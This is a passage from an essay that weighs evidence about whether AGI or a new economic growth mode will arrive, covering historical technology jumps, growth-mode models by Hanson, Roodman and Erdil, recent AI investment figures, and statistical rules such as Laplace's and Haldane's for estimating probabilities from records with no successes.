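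Some of the jumps in this study did not surprise the people involved. Businessmen had planned the transatlantic telegraph and failed at it several times before it worked. Grace argues that forecasters could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and could not cross an ocean until they reached a certain speed. Aeroplanes similarly improved faster than ocean liners before they could cross the Atlantic. The Wrights' machine flew no faster than a liner, so if it could have made the crossing in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. By 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed without stopping, aircraft were about four times as fast as the fastest liners.

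The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they offered their figures only as a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a clear jump equal to at least 100 years of progress about once in a thousand years. Sharp changes in the rate of progress were more common. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace thought a jump might therefore signal faster progress to come, but described this as a quick observation that needs checking.

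### What the surprises are evidence for

Newcomb's article is a useful test of how we remember experts' mistakes because he dismissed several ideas in it, but people quote only his dismissal of flying machines. He pointed out that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle, after thousands of years of attempts. He ridiculed an expedition funded by Congress that tried to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. He also doubted that airships, as opposed to winged flying machines, would ever carry passengers and freight in ordinary service. He was right about the first two and, apart from a few decades of Zeppelins, about the third. In 1911, two years after Newcomb's death, Scientific American quoted his argument against flying machines and asked what he would say if he were alive to see a pilot fly from St. Louis to New York.

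This kind of selection can badly distort the apparent error rate. Suppose experts rule out 100 proposals and are wrong about 5 of them. If people remember all 5 mistakes but only 2 of the 95 correct denials, then 5 of the 7 denials they recall, or 71 percent, were wrong, while the true error rate is 5 percent. Clarke's Law has the same problem because it is based on memorable cases. Nobody seems to have counted how often distinguished scientists are right when they call something impossible.

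The cases show that a denial should be judged by the range of methods it covers. The proof about the circle covers every possible construction with ruler and compass. Newcomb's argument about flight covered only the wings and engines he could imagine, and Rutherford's covered only the methods physicists had in 1933. An argument that no known method will work is a good reason to expect a delay but a weak reason to say "never". Most arguments against AGI are of this weaker kind, since the existence of brains rules out a proof that covers every design.

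Unforeseen inventions support a different conclusion, which Newcomb had already drawn. He expected the twentieth century to advance in ways no one could anticipate, with results more surprising than the airship. But he thought past wonders were no reason to expect the airship itself, which people had sought for so long without success. He was right that the century would bring unforeseen advances, but wrong about the airship. Sixty years later Clarke used him as a warning, but he also expected some inventions to affect society more than any prophet could imagine.

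The AI Impacts figures imply that a large, clear jump is much more likely in at least one of many trends than in any particular one. If a trend has a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump each year, the chance of one in a given century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. For 38 such trends, if they are independent, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.999³⁸⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. One of taw's defenders made this point in the comments, agreeing that some technology would change things but denying that anyone knew which.

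The reply therefore defeats taw's inference from failed prophecies to a world that stays much as it is. But AGI and the intelligence explosion are old predictions, so their probability has to come from the top row or from direct evidence about AI. The reply lends more support to a new growth mode, which could have any cause, so its probability should include the chance that an invention nobody has thought of yet causes it.

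## What does the history of economic growth say about another transition?

We can try to estimate the chance of a new growth mode, whatever its cause, by looking at how growth has changed pace before. Robin Hanson does this in the best-known rival to taw's outside view. The world economy has sped up enormously at least twice, and Hanson thinks it could well do so again within a century.

### Hanson's growth modes

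Hanson tracks world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded it for most of history, but until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so population size is a rough guide to how much they produced.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson starts with about 10,000 human ancestors 2 million years ago. By the time farming began, there were about 4 million people. That is nearly nine doublings, or one about every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, output came to double about every 15 years.

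| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

As Hanson reads the history, each change of growth mode took much less time than the economy took to double in the old mode. Most inventions, including writing and computers, appeared within a mode and didn't change its growth rate.

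Hanson assumes that the next speed-up in growth will be about as large as the last two, which were 250-fold and 60-fold. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives about three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range is shorter, a week to a month. It fits an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000), which treats industry as still taking over from farming and heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives about 1.3 and 5.5 weeks.

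The date of the next transition depends on how many doublings the industrial mode will last. By 2008 the economy had already doubled ten times in this mode, more than it did under hunting or farming, so by that comparison the transition is overdue. Hanson also compared industry with the much older growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, it had six left in 2008, and at 15 years each they would end in about 2098. Hanson's date of about 2075 requires them to average 11 years, which again makes sense only if growth is still speeding up towards the doubling time of 6.3 years.

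The world economy does not seem to be doubling every 6.3 years. That would require growth of nearly 12 percent a year, but world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, which is less than 4 percent a year. A doubling time of three weeks to three months is therefore the safer reading of Hanson's pattern, and 2098 is a safer date for the next transition than 2075.

This forecast doesn't mention AI, but Hanson argued separately that AI is the most likely cause of another transition. A change that improves only one sector can't do much for the whole economy. Manufacturing, for example, is less than a tenth of the US economy. But wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly everything. Firms could build these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the machines would get cheaper as fast as computers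 do. This inside-view argument makes it more believable that the historical pattern will continue, because it describes how that could happen.

### The case against a basement AI

Hanson used the same history to argue against a sudden takeover by a single AI. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he observed that each new mode seems to have given its pioneers a smaller advantage over everyone else than the previous mode did. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not get far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that the next transition would produce only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

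Hanson suggested several reasons for this. People have become better at copying each other's ideas, so a new method can spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Economies also depend on each other more, which makes it harder for one small group to leave the rest behind. Finally, if a pioneer's head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, pioneers now have fewer generations in which to pull ahead, because doubling times have shortened. With 25-year generations, one doubling took 10,000 generations of hunters but less than one generation of industrial workers. Hanson admitted that this last reason is sensitive to the length of a generation, which could be very short for software.

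A commenter on his post replied that farming and factories were easy to imitate, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. So far, rivals have kept up anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes freely available models, many of them Chinese, whose abilities are improving quickly. But a short delay would matter more in Hanson's next growth mode than it does now. If the leading part of the economy doubles every two weeks, a rival a month behind is behind by a factor of four.

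### What a handful of transitions can support

Hanson's pattern comes from very few cases. Of the four jumps he listed in 2008, only the shifts to farming and industry are changes from one rate of economic growth to another. The earlier ones involve the growth of brains, which is not a measure of economic output.

With so few cases, the forecast depends heavily on how one describes them. Hanson's paper combines an old and a new mode in two ways. The simpler way adds them together. The other uses the formula

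output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are what the old and new modes would produce alone, and a sets how sharp the change between them is. If a is 1, this is simple addition. Hanson's estimate was 2.4 for the change to farming, which was sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was very gradual. Simple addition can't produce such a gradual change, so to fit the data that way, he had to insert an extra mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. The speed-ups on either side of it are only about 15-fold and 4-fold, and a future speed-up of that size would be much less dramatic.

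| How the modes combine | What Hanson assumes stays similar | Possible dates for the next transition | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Growth of the whole economy during a mode | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 18 days to 4 years |
| Gradual or sharp change | Growth of the whole economy during a mode | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Gradual or sharp change | Growth of the mode's own part while it dominates | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

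The two ways of combining modes fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but the longest doubling time in the table is about 160 times the shortest. Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. He also revised his estimates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time of one month to four years, but by May 2000 he preferred about two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

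Hanson tested his method on the past. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. But the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the method can follow a transition that has already begun. Nobody can use this kind of test to check whether the method would have predicted a transition before it started. Karnofsky, who thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess, concedes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

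### One long acceleration

The economist David Roodman, in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, modelled world output since 10,000 BC as a single accelerating process:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Y is world output and s is a constant. Sandberg discussed the same equation for knowledge, with φ equal to 1 + B, so growth accelerates if B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, each time output doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, and in this model output reaches infinity at a definite date.

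We might expect growth to accelerate because everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles the first three, output doubles, because this is like adding a second copy of the economy. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, which is a 9-fold increase, compared with 4-fold in the first round.

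Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and ran the model 10,000 times from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. He did not believe output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

He also tested the model by fitting it to earlier data and comparing its projections with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs that started in 1700, and the results for 1870 and 1913 were nearly as extreme. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicted. So a smooth curve underestimates output during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in recent decades. On the curve's central path to 2047, output would double between 2019 and about 2028, which requires growth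 of about 8 percent a year, far more than the world economy has achieved.

In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated two thousand years of population growth and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. For most of history, more output had fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restart the loop if machines can do the research that those extra people would have done, but we can't confirm that from the old population figures.

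### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence for a long acceleration in growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced a widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what seems to have been a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data were somewhat better but did not clearly show growth speeding up before modern times. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. If the change was a one-off, we have less reason to expect another transition.

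The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this in a reply. He accepted that the population in the year 1 is too uncertain to show whether growth was speeding up. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if it only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it about 100 times over those 10,000 years, which is believable, so we can't infer any acceleration.

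Christiano thought that throwing out the bad data should leave people uncertain between the theories rather than favour separate modes. A model with three modes ought to fit better than a single curve because it has more adjustable numbers. He also argued that we believe in sharp revolutions mainly because historians describe them that way. AI Impacts took no position, but found in a very crude check that the Industrial Revolution was almost exactly on the earlier trend.

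This dispute affects forecasts less than one might expect. Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both allow for an enormous speed-up in growth this century. Only Garfinkel's view, that growth sped up once for reasons peculiar to its time, implies a lower chance of another speed-up. Christiano concluded "maybe, maybe not" from the history, which he considered enough to undermine a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The premodern data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

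### Erdil's probability

Hanson gave dates but no probability for them. Ege Erdil supplied one in *Phase Transitions and AGI* (2022), an essay for Metaculus, a forecasting site. He assumed that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has lasted, and treated that chance as unknown. He started from a standard prior that favours no particular value, then updated it on hunting, which lasted 8.9 doublings, farming, which lasted 7.5, and industry, which had lasted 10 without ending. The result is equivalent to this formula:

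P(more than x further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The 26.4 is the number of doublings so far, and the exponent is the number of growth modes that have ended. For the next two doublings, the formula gives a chance of no transition of (26.4 / 28.4)², or 86 percent, so the chance of a transition is 14 percent. Two doublings take about 40 years if the economy doubles every 20. Over five doublings, or about a century, the chance of a transition is 29 percent.

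Adding the 16 doublings of brain growth as a third finished mode lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings only from 14 to 13 percent. The assumed distribution matters more. Erdil also tried one that makes very long modes more likely, which reduces the chance to about 5 percent. He preferred the first distribution because the second gives substantial weight to thousands of further doublings, which are probably physically impossible.

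Moving from 14 percent to even odds would require evidence that is about six times as likely if a transition is coming within two doublings as if it isn't. In 2022 Erdil thought the evidence from AI fell far short of that. He also gave AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause if a transition came within about a century. He did not go higher because nobody in 1400 could have identified industry as the source of the next growth mode.

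Erdil's 14 percent estimate assumes that a faster mode will eventually replace the industrial one. The industrial mode might instead slow down and never be replaced, and we can't estimate how likely that is from a reference class that contains only past speed-ups. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that industry is the final mode should roughly halve the estimate, to about 7 percent. That is still far above the near-zero chance that taw inferred from failed prophecies.

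### A century of steady growth

Sceptics can choose a different reference class from the same history by using only the years with good records. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* argues that explosive growth is possible, but acknowledges that economic growth has been roughly constant since 1900. In industrial countries, output per person has risen at a fairly stable rate for a century. Hanson himself noted that no technology had much visible effect on the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003. That period includes the spread of computers, so sceptics can argue that AI may not have much effect on growth either.

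This steady growth is strong evidence against explosive growth in the next few years and against Roodman's curve, which implies that growth should have kept rising. It is weaker evidence against Hanson, who expects steady growth in the middle of a growth mode. A century of industrial growth is only five to seven doublings, and somebody in 1500 could have pointed to thousands of years of slow growth. Growth also looks less steady over a longer period, since income per person in Britain roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and then rose fivefold in the twentieth.

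In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the whole economy. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Even if methods improve quickly, adoption can take longer because people and organisations have to change how they work, and in areas such as medicine they have good reason to be careful. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines planned around steam.

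This class has a better record behind it than taw's, and it explains why impressive AI can coexist with ordinary growth. Hanson's argument about labour is the obvious reply, since AGI could itself do some of the rearranging that people had to do when factories adopted electricity. It would still have to wait for permits, construction and customers. The comparison with electricity is therefore most convincing for AI that assists workers and gets weaker as AI replaces them.

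FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a more mathematical objection, that forecasts of explosive growth are sensitive to a small change in one exponent. If machines can do all the work, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of capital. If a fixed share of output goes into new capital, K's growth rate is proportional to K^(α−1). As with φ in Sandberg's equation, growth explodes only if α is above 1, and slows down if α is even slightly below 1.

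That objection is strong against infinite output but weaker against a faster growth mode. If α is 0.95, a thousandfold increase in capital lowers the growth rate by only about 30 percent, because 1,000^(−0.05) is about 0.71. An economy could double rapidly many times before diminishing returns became noticeable. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to an intelligence explosion, that good ideas get harder to find.

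### What AI has added so far

AI has already changed what American companies spend money on. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that they will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of US output a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

The AI boom has had a small effect on US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the extra data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. Furman estimates that the extra data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent together with the accompanying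 stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend.

Furman's figures are for the total change in the level of GDP since the boom began in mid-2024. The research firm Capital Economics estimates a larger effect. It says AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 alone and would add about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Both effects are small compared with a new growth mode. Even with a doubling time of four years, the slowest Hanson estimates, the economy would grow 19 percent a year.

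These estimates also don't show whether AI is starting a new growth mode, because building data centres raises output whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful. For a new growth mode, AI would have to greatly increase how much the economy can produce. Furman sees a few signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large", and left them out of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues also found small effects so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting effects are likely.

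The small effects probably shouldn't lower the chance of a transition by much, because past transitions gave little warning. Erdil estimated that people could see one coming less than half the time the economy takes to double, which today means less than a decade ahead. Suppose that fully automated businesses make up 0.1 percent of the economy and double every year. In the first year they add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth, which nobody would notice. After seven years they make up more than a tenth of the economy and add over ten percentage points to growth.

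The rapid growth of AI companies is weak evidence for another transition. Hanson pointed out in his original paper that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, and that almost all of them slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits their growth.

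## What probability follows from a record with no successes?

taw gave no count of past beliefs in a coming new world, so suppose there have been 200 and every one failed. The observed success rate is 0 out of 200, but the chance for the next case can still be above zero, because rare events are often missing from a record this short. If each belief had an independent 1 percent chance of coming true, the probability of 200 failures in a row would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 82 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be less than one in a billion. So the record practically rules out 10 percent, but it can hardly tell 0.1 percent from zero.

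Treating an event as impossible because it has not yet been observed can do harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's own daughter became the first to test positive. The disorder affects about 1 child in 250,000. If the test never gave false alarms, as the record of 0 in 13,000 might suggest, the baby certainly had it. After consulting medical experts, Winkler, Smith and Fryback put the false alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, which lowered the chance that she had the disorder to about 5 percent.

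### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in n independent cases, doctors can quickly estimate the upper limit for its rate, at 95 percent confidence, as about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this method to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

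The 3 comes from asking which rate p would produce n failures in a row only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After 200 failures, the 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/200, or 1.5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

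This is a limit on the underlying rate, not an estimate of it, so anyone who has to give a single probability for case 201 needs a prior.

### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every case has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before seeing any results we should regard all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). These assumptions determine the chance of success after n failures.

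A ball lands at random on a line of length 1, at a distance p from the left end. Each trial is another ball thrown at random, and it succeeds if the ball lands to the left of the first, which happens with probability p. After n failures, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls, so the next trial succeeds only if the new ball lands to the left of all of them. The new ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

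Calculus gives the same answer. The probability of n failures, averaged over all values of p, is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

and the probability of n failures followed by a success is

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(n + 2), which is the rule of succession for a record with no successes. With s successes in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if we had seen one success and one failure before we started counting.

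After 200 failures, the chance of success in the next case is therefore 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. That is low, but probably higher than what a sceptic means by "very low."

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. As Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. People have made fun of the calculation ever since, but the rule only applies when we know nothing beyond the count.

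### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a prior probability of zero to anything that logic doesn't rule out. He named this advice after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the prior odds by some factor, so odds of zero stay at zero. Someone who gave the Singularity a probability of zero would have to keep it there even if the economy began doubling every month. With a prior of one in a million, evidence that is a million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would raise the probability to about 50 percent.

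taw didn't break Cromwell's rule, having concluded only that the chance was very low. Laplace, oddly, did break it. A uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many values of p, so any single value gets none, including p = 0. It therefore assumes from the start that the claim "this never happens" is false, and no run of failures can make that claim probable. After 200 failures, the rule of succession still gives an even chance of at least one success in the next 201 cases. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that this sort of result "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

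### The sceptic's best reply

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane published a remedy in 1932, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) drew new attention to it in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. The sceptic's version assigns half of the prior probability to the claim that this kind of thing never happens and spreads the other half uniformly over p, as Laplace did.

If the claim is true, n failures are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1), from the first integral above. Since the two halves started out equal, the probability of "never" after n failures is

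1 / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 200 failures, the probability that "never" is true is 201/202, or 99.5 percent. The next case can succeed only if "never" is false, which has probability 1/202. If it is false, the chance that the next case succeeds is also 1/202. The overall chance of success is therefore (1/202)², or about 1 in 41,000.

The sceptic doesn't need to start with as much as half. If w is the prior probability of "never", the chance for the next case is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)). For 200 failures this gives:

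| Prior probability of "never" | Probability of "never" after 200 failures | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 202 |
| 1% | 67% | 1 in 612 |
| 10% | 96% | 1 in 4,713 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 1 in 40,804 |

Someone who starts with only a 1 percent credence that new worlds never come should raise it to about two-thirds after 200 failures. This supports taw's conclusion much better than the bare success rate does, because it shows how a finite record can justify a near-zero probability without anyone assuming zero at the start.

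The figure of 1 in 41,000 applies only to the next case, but taw's conclusion had no time limit. If "never" is false, p is above zero, and a success must come eventually if the cases keep coming. The chance that one ever comes is therefore the full probability that "never" is false, which is 1/202, or 0.5 percent.

### Whether the failures share a cause

Haldane's prior makes sense when a single reason could explain every failure. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. We can reasonably suspect that one fact about numbers explains all these results and also applies to the numbers nobody has checked. Similarly, every perpetual motion machine failed because of a law that also applies to the next one.

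Laplace's rule and Haldane's both apply only if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. More precisely, we must judge the cases exchangeable, meaning that our probability for any set of results doesn't depend on their order. As Zabell explains, this condition replaced the older idea that observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn. If we have a specific reason to think that case 201 differs from the first 200, the cases aren't exchangeable and the calculation doesn't apply.

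The prophecies may have failed because no god intervenes in history, which would rule out every promised kingdom of heaven but has no bearing on what engineers can build. They may also have failed because large societies can't change quickly. That would count against an intelligence explosion and a new growth mode, but the Industrial Revolution makes it doubtful that any such law exists. Neither cause would be much of an obstacle to AGI by itself.

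A little doubt about whether the Singularity shares the cause of the prophets' failures changes the probability a lot, just as a little weight on a second reference class does. If a sceptic is 90 percent sure that whatever made the prophets wrong also applies to the Singularity, and would give it a 5 percent chance if that cause didn't apply, the probability rises from 1 in 41,000 to about 0.5 percent.

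The count of 200 may also be too high, because the failures of prophets who expected the same event aren't independent. If only 20 of the failures were independent, Laplace's rule would give 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, and Haldane's would give 1 in 484.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

Forecasters have also applied the rule of succession to AGI, where the failures are years of research instead of prophecies. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, starts the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

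65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule would have given absurd answers in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. The first-year figure was clearly too high, even without hindsight, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson's later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, adds two similar cases. The rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons. It would have given the same chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year.

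Updating on failures doesn't fully remove the excess optimism in the starting estimate. If we had started with a more realistic probability in 1956, the probability for 2036 would be lower too.

The rule also depends on the unit of time. Nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length of a trial, and each choice of unit gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first one:

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 without it |
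|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The unit makes a large difference at first but almost none after 64 years. The starting date is a bigger problem. If we count from 2000, roughly when a computer as powerful as a human brain first became affordable by Davidson's estimate, the rule gives a 43 percent chance by 2036. If we count from 1800, it gives 7 percent.

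### Starting from a lower chance

The uniform prior is a beta distribution, and other beta distributions let us start from something more sensible than 50 percent. Davidson specifies a beta prior by two numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how fast the chance of success falls as failures accumulate.

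We can think of the prior as an imaginary record of vN trials with v successes. Adding n real failures gives v successes in vN + n trials, so the chance for the next trial is

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Jeffreys proposed a prior that also starts at 50 percent but has v = 0.5. After 200 failures it gives a probability of 1/402, about half the 1/202 that Laplace's rule gives, though statisticians regard both as ways to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues warn that when the record has no successes, priors that are all supposed to be neutral can lead to very different conclusions, so nobody can claim that their conclusion comes from the data alone.

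To see what v does, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100:

| Virtual successes (v) | Chance after 50 failures | Chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

A small v suits someone who thinks the task is either very easy or very hard, because a few failures would then rule out "very easy". Someone who already has good evidence about the difficulty, perhaps from many similar projects, learns little from each failure and so would choose a large v.

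When v is 1, there is a neat formula for longer periods. The chance of failing in each of the next m trials is

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

chance of success within m further trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 64 failed years, the probability of success in the next 16 years is 16/179, or about 9 percent, less than half of what Laplace's rule gives. For a first-trial probability of 1/N, the formula also gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, which makes N easier to choose. Choosing 1/100 means assuming that, at the start, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 99 years.

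This also mostly solves the problem of the unit. A chance of 1/100 in the first year corresponds to roughly 1/1,200 in the first month. Working in months, with 768 failures and 192 trials to come, we again get about 9 percent.

Under the formula, a run of failures barely lowers the probability of success if that probability was already low. Sixty-four failures reduce a first-trial probability of 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce one of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,064. A sceptic who gives AGI a tiny chance therefore can't base that estimate on the failures since 1956 alone. Most of the doubt has to come from a belief, held before the research began, that the task would take many centuries.

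Choosing N requires outside information, which doctors routinely use. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, none of 167 patients given a new X-ray dye had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the reaction rate, and Laplace's rule gives a 0.6 percent chance that the next patient will have one. But an older dye caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. With a prior centred on that rate, the chance for the next patient is 0.02 percent. For AGI, the comparable information has to come from reference classes of other ambitious technologies, which Davidson uses to set N.

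All of these formulas assume that the chance of success is the same in every trial, and only our estimate of it changes. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected, as one of taw's critics had, that later attempts should have a better chance because technology improves. If so, a failed year can bring success closer even while the formula lowers its estimate. Davidson checked how much this matters by comparing the formula with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The stepwise model gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their estimates agreed to within a factor of two. One reason is that the stepwise model didn't fix the number of steps left, so there might be only one. Evidence about how close researchers are has to be added separately.

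### A rule without a unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) look for a rule that needs neither a unit of time nor a reference class. They imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. Their answers differ because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before the observations, Ada's prior gave a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade, and Byron's gave 1/11.

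If we go on dividing the decade into shorter trials, the answer approaches exactly 1/2. In general, when something hasn't happened during a time T, the chance that it won't happen during a further time t approaches

1/(1 + t/T)

so the chance that it will happen is t/(T + t). For AGI, with T = 64 and t = 16, that is 16/80, or 20 percent. Only the ratio of the two periods matters, so years and months give the same result.

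Another derivation of the formula shows what it assumes. Sevilla and Erdil looked for a prior over the rate of earthquakes that stays the same whatever unit we measure the rate in. The only such prior puts so much weight on tiny rates that a record with no successes implies that none will ever come. They call this absurd and avoid it by adding one virtual success, which amounts to assuming that very low rates are less likely. taw might not find the original conclusion absurd. The formula is a sensible default for someone who already accepts that the event can happen, but it gives anyone who doubts that no reason to change their mind.

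Like Laplace's rule, it also gives new projects a high chance of early success. One year into AI research, it would have given a 90 percent chance of AGI within the next nine years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In those cases they recommend an informed prior like Davidson's.

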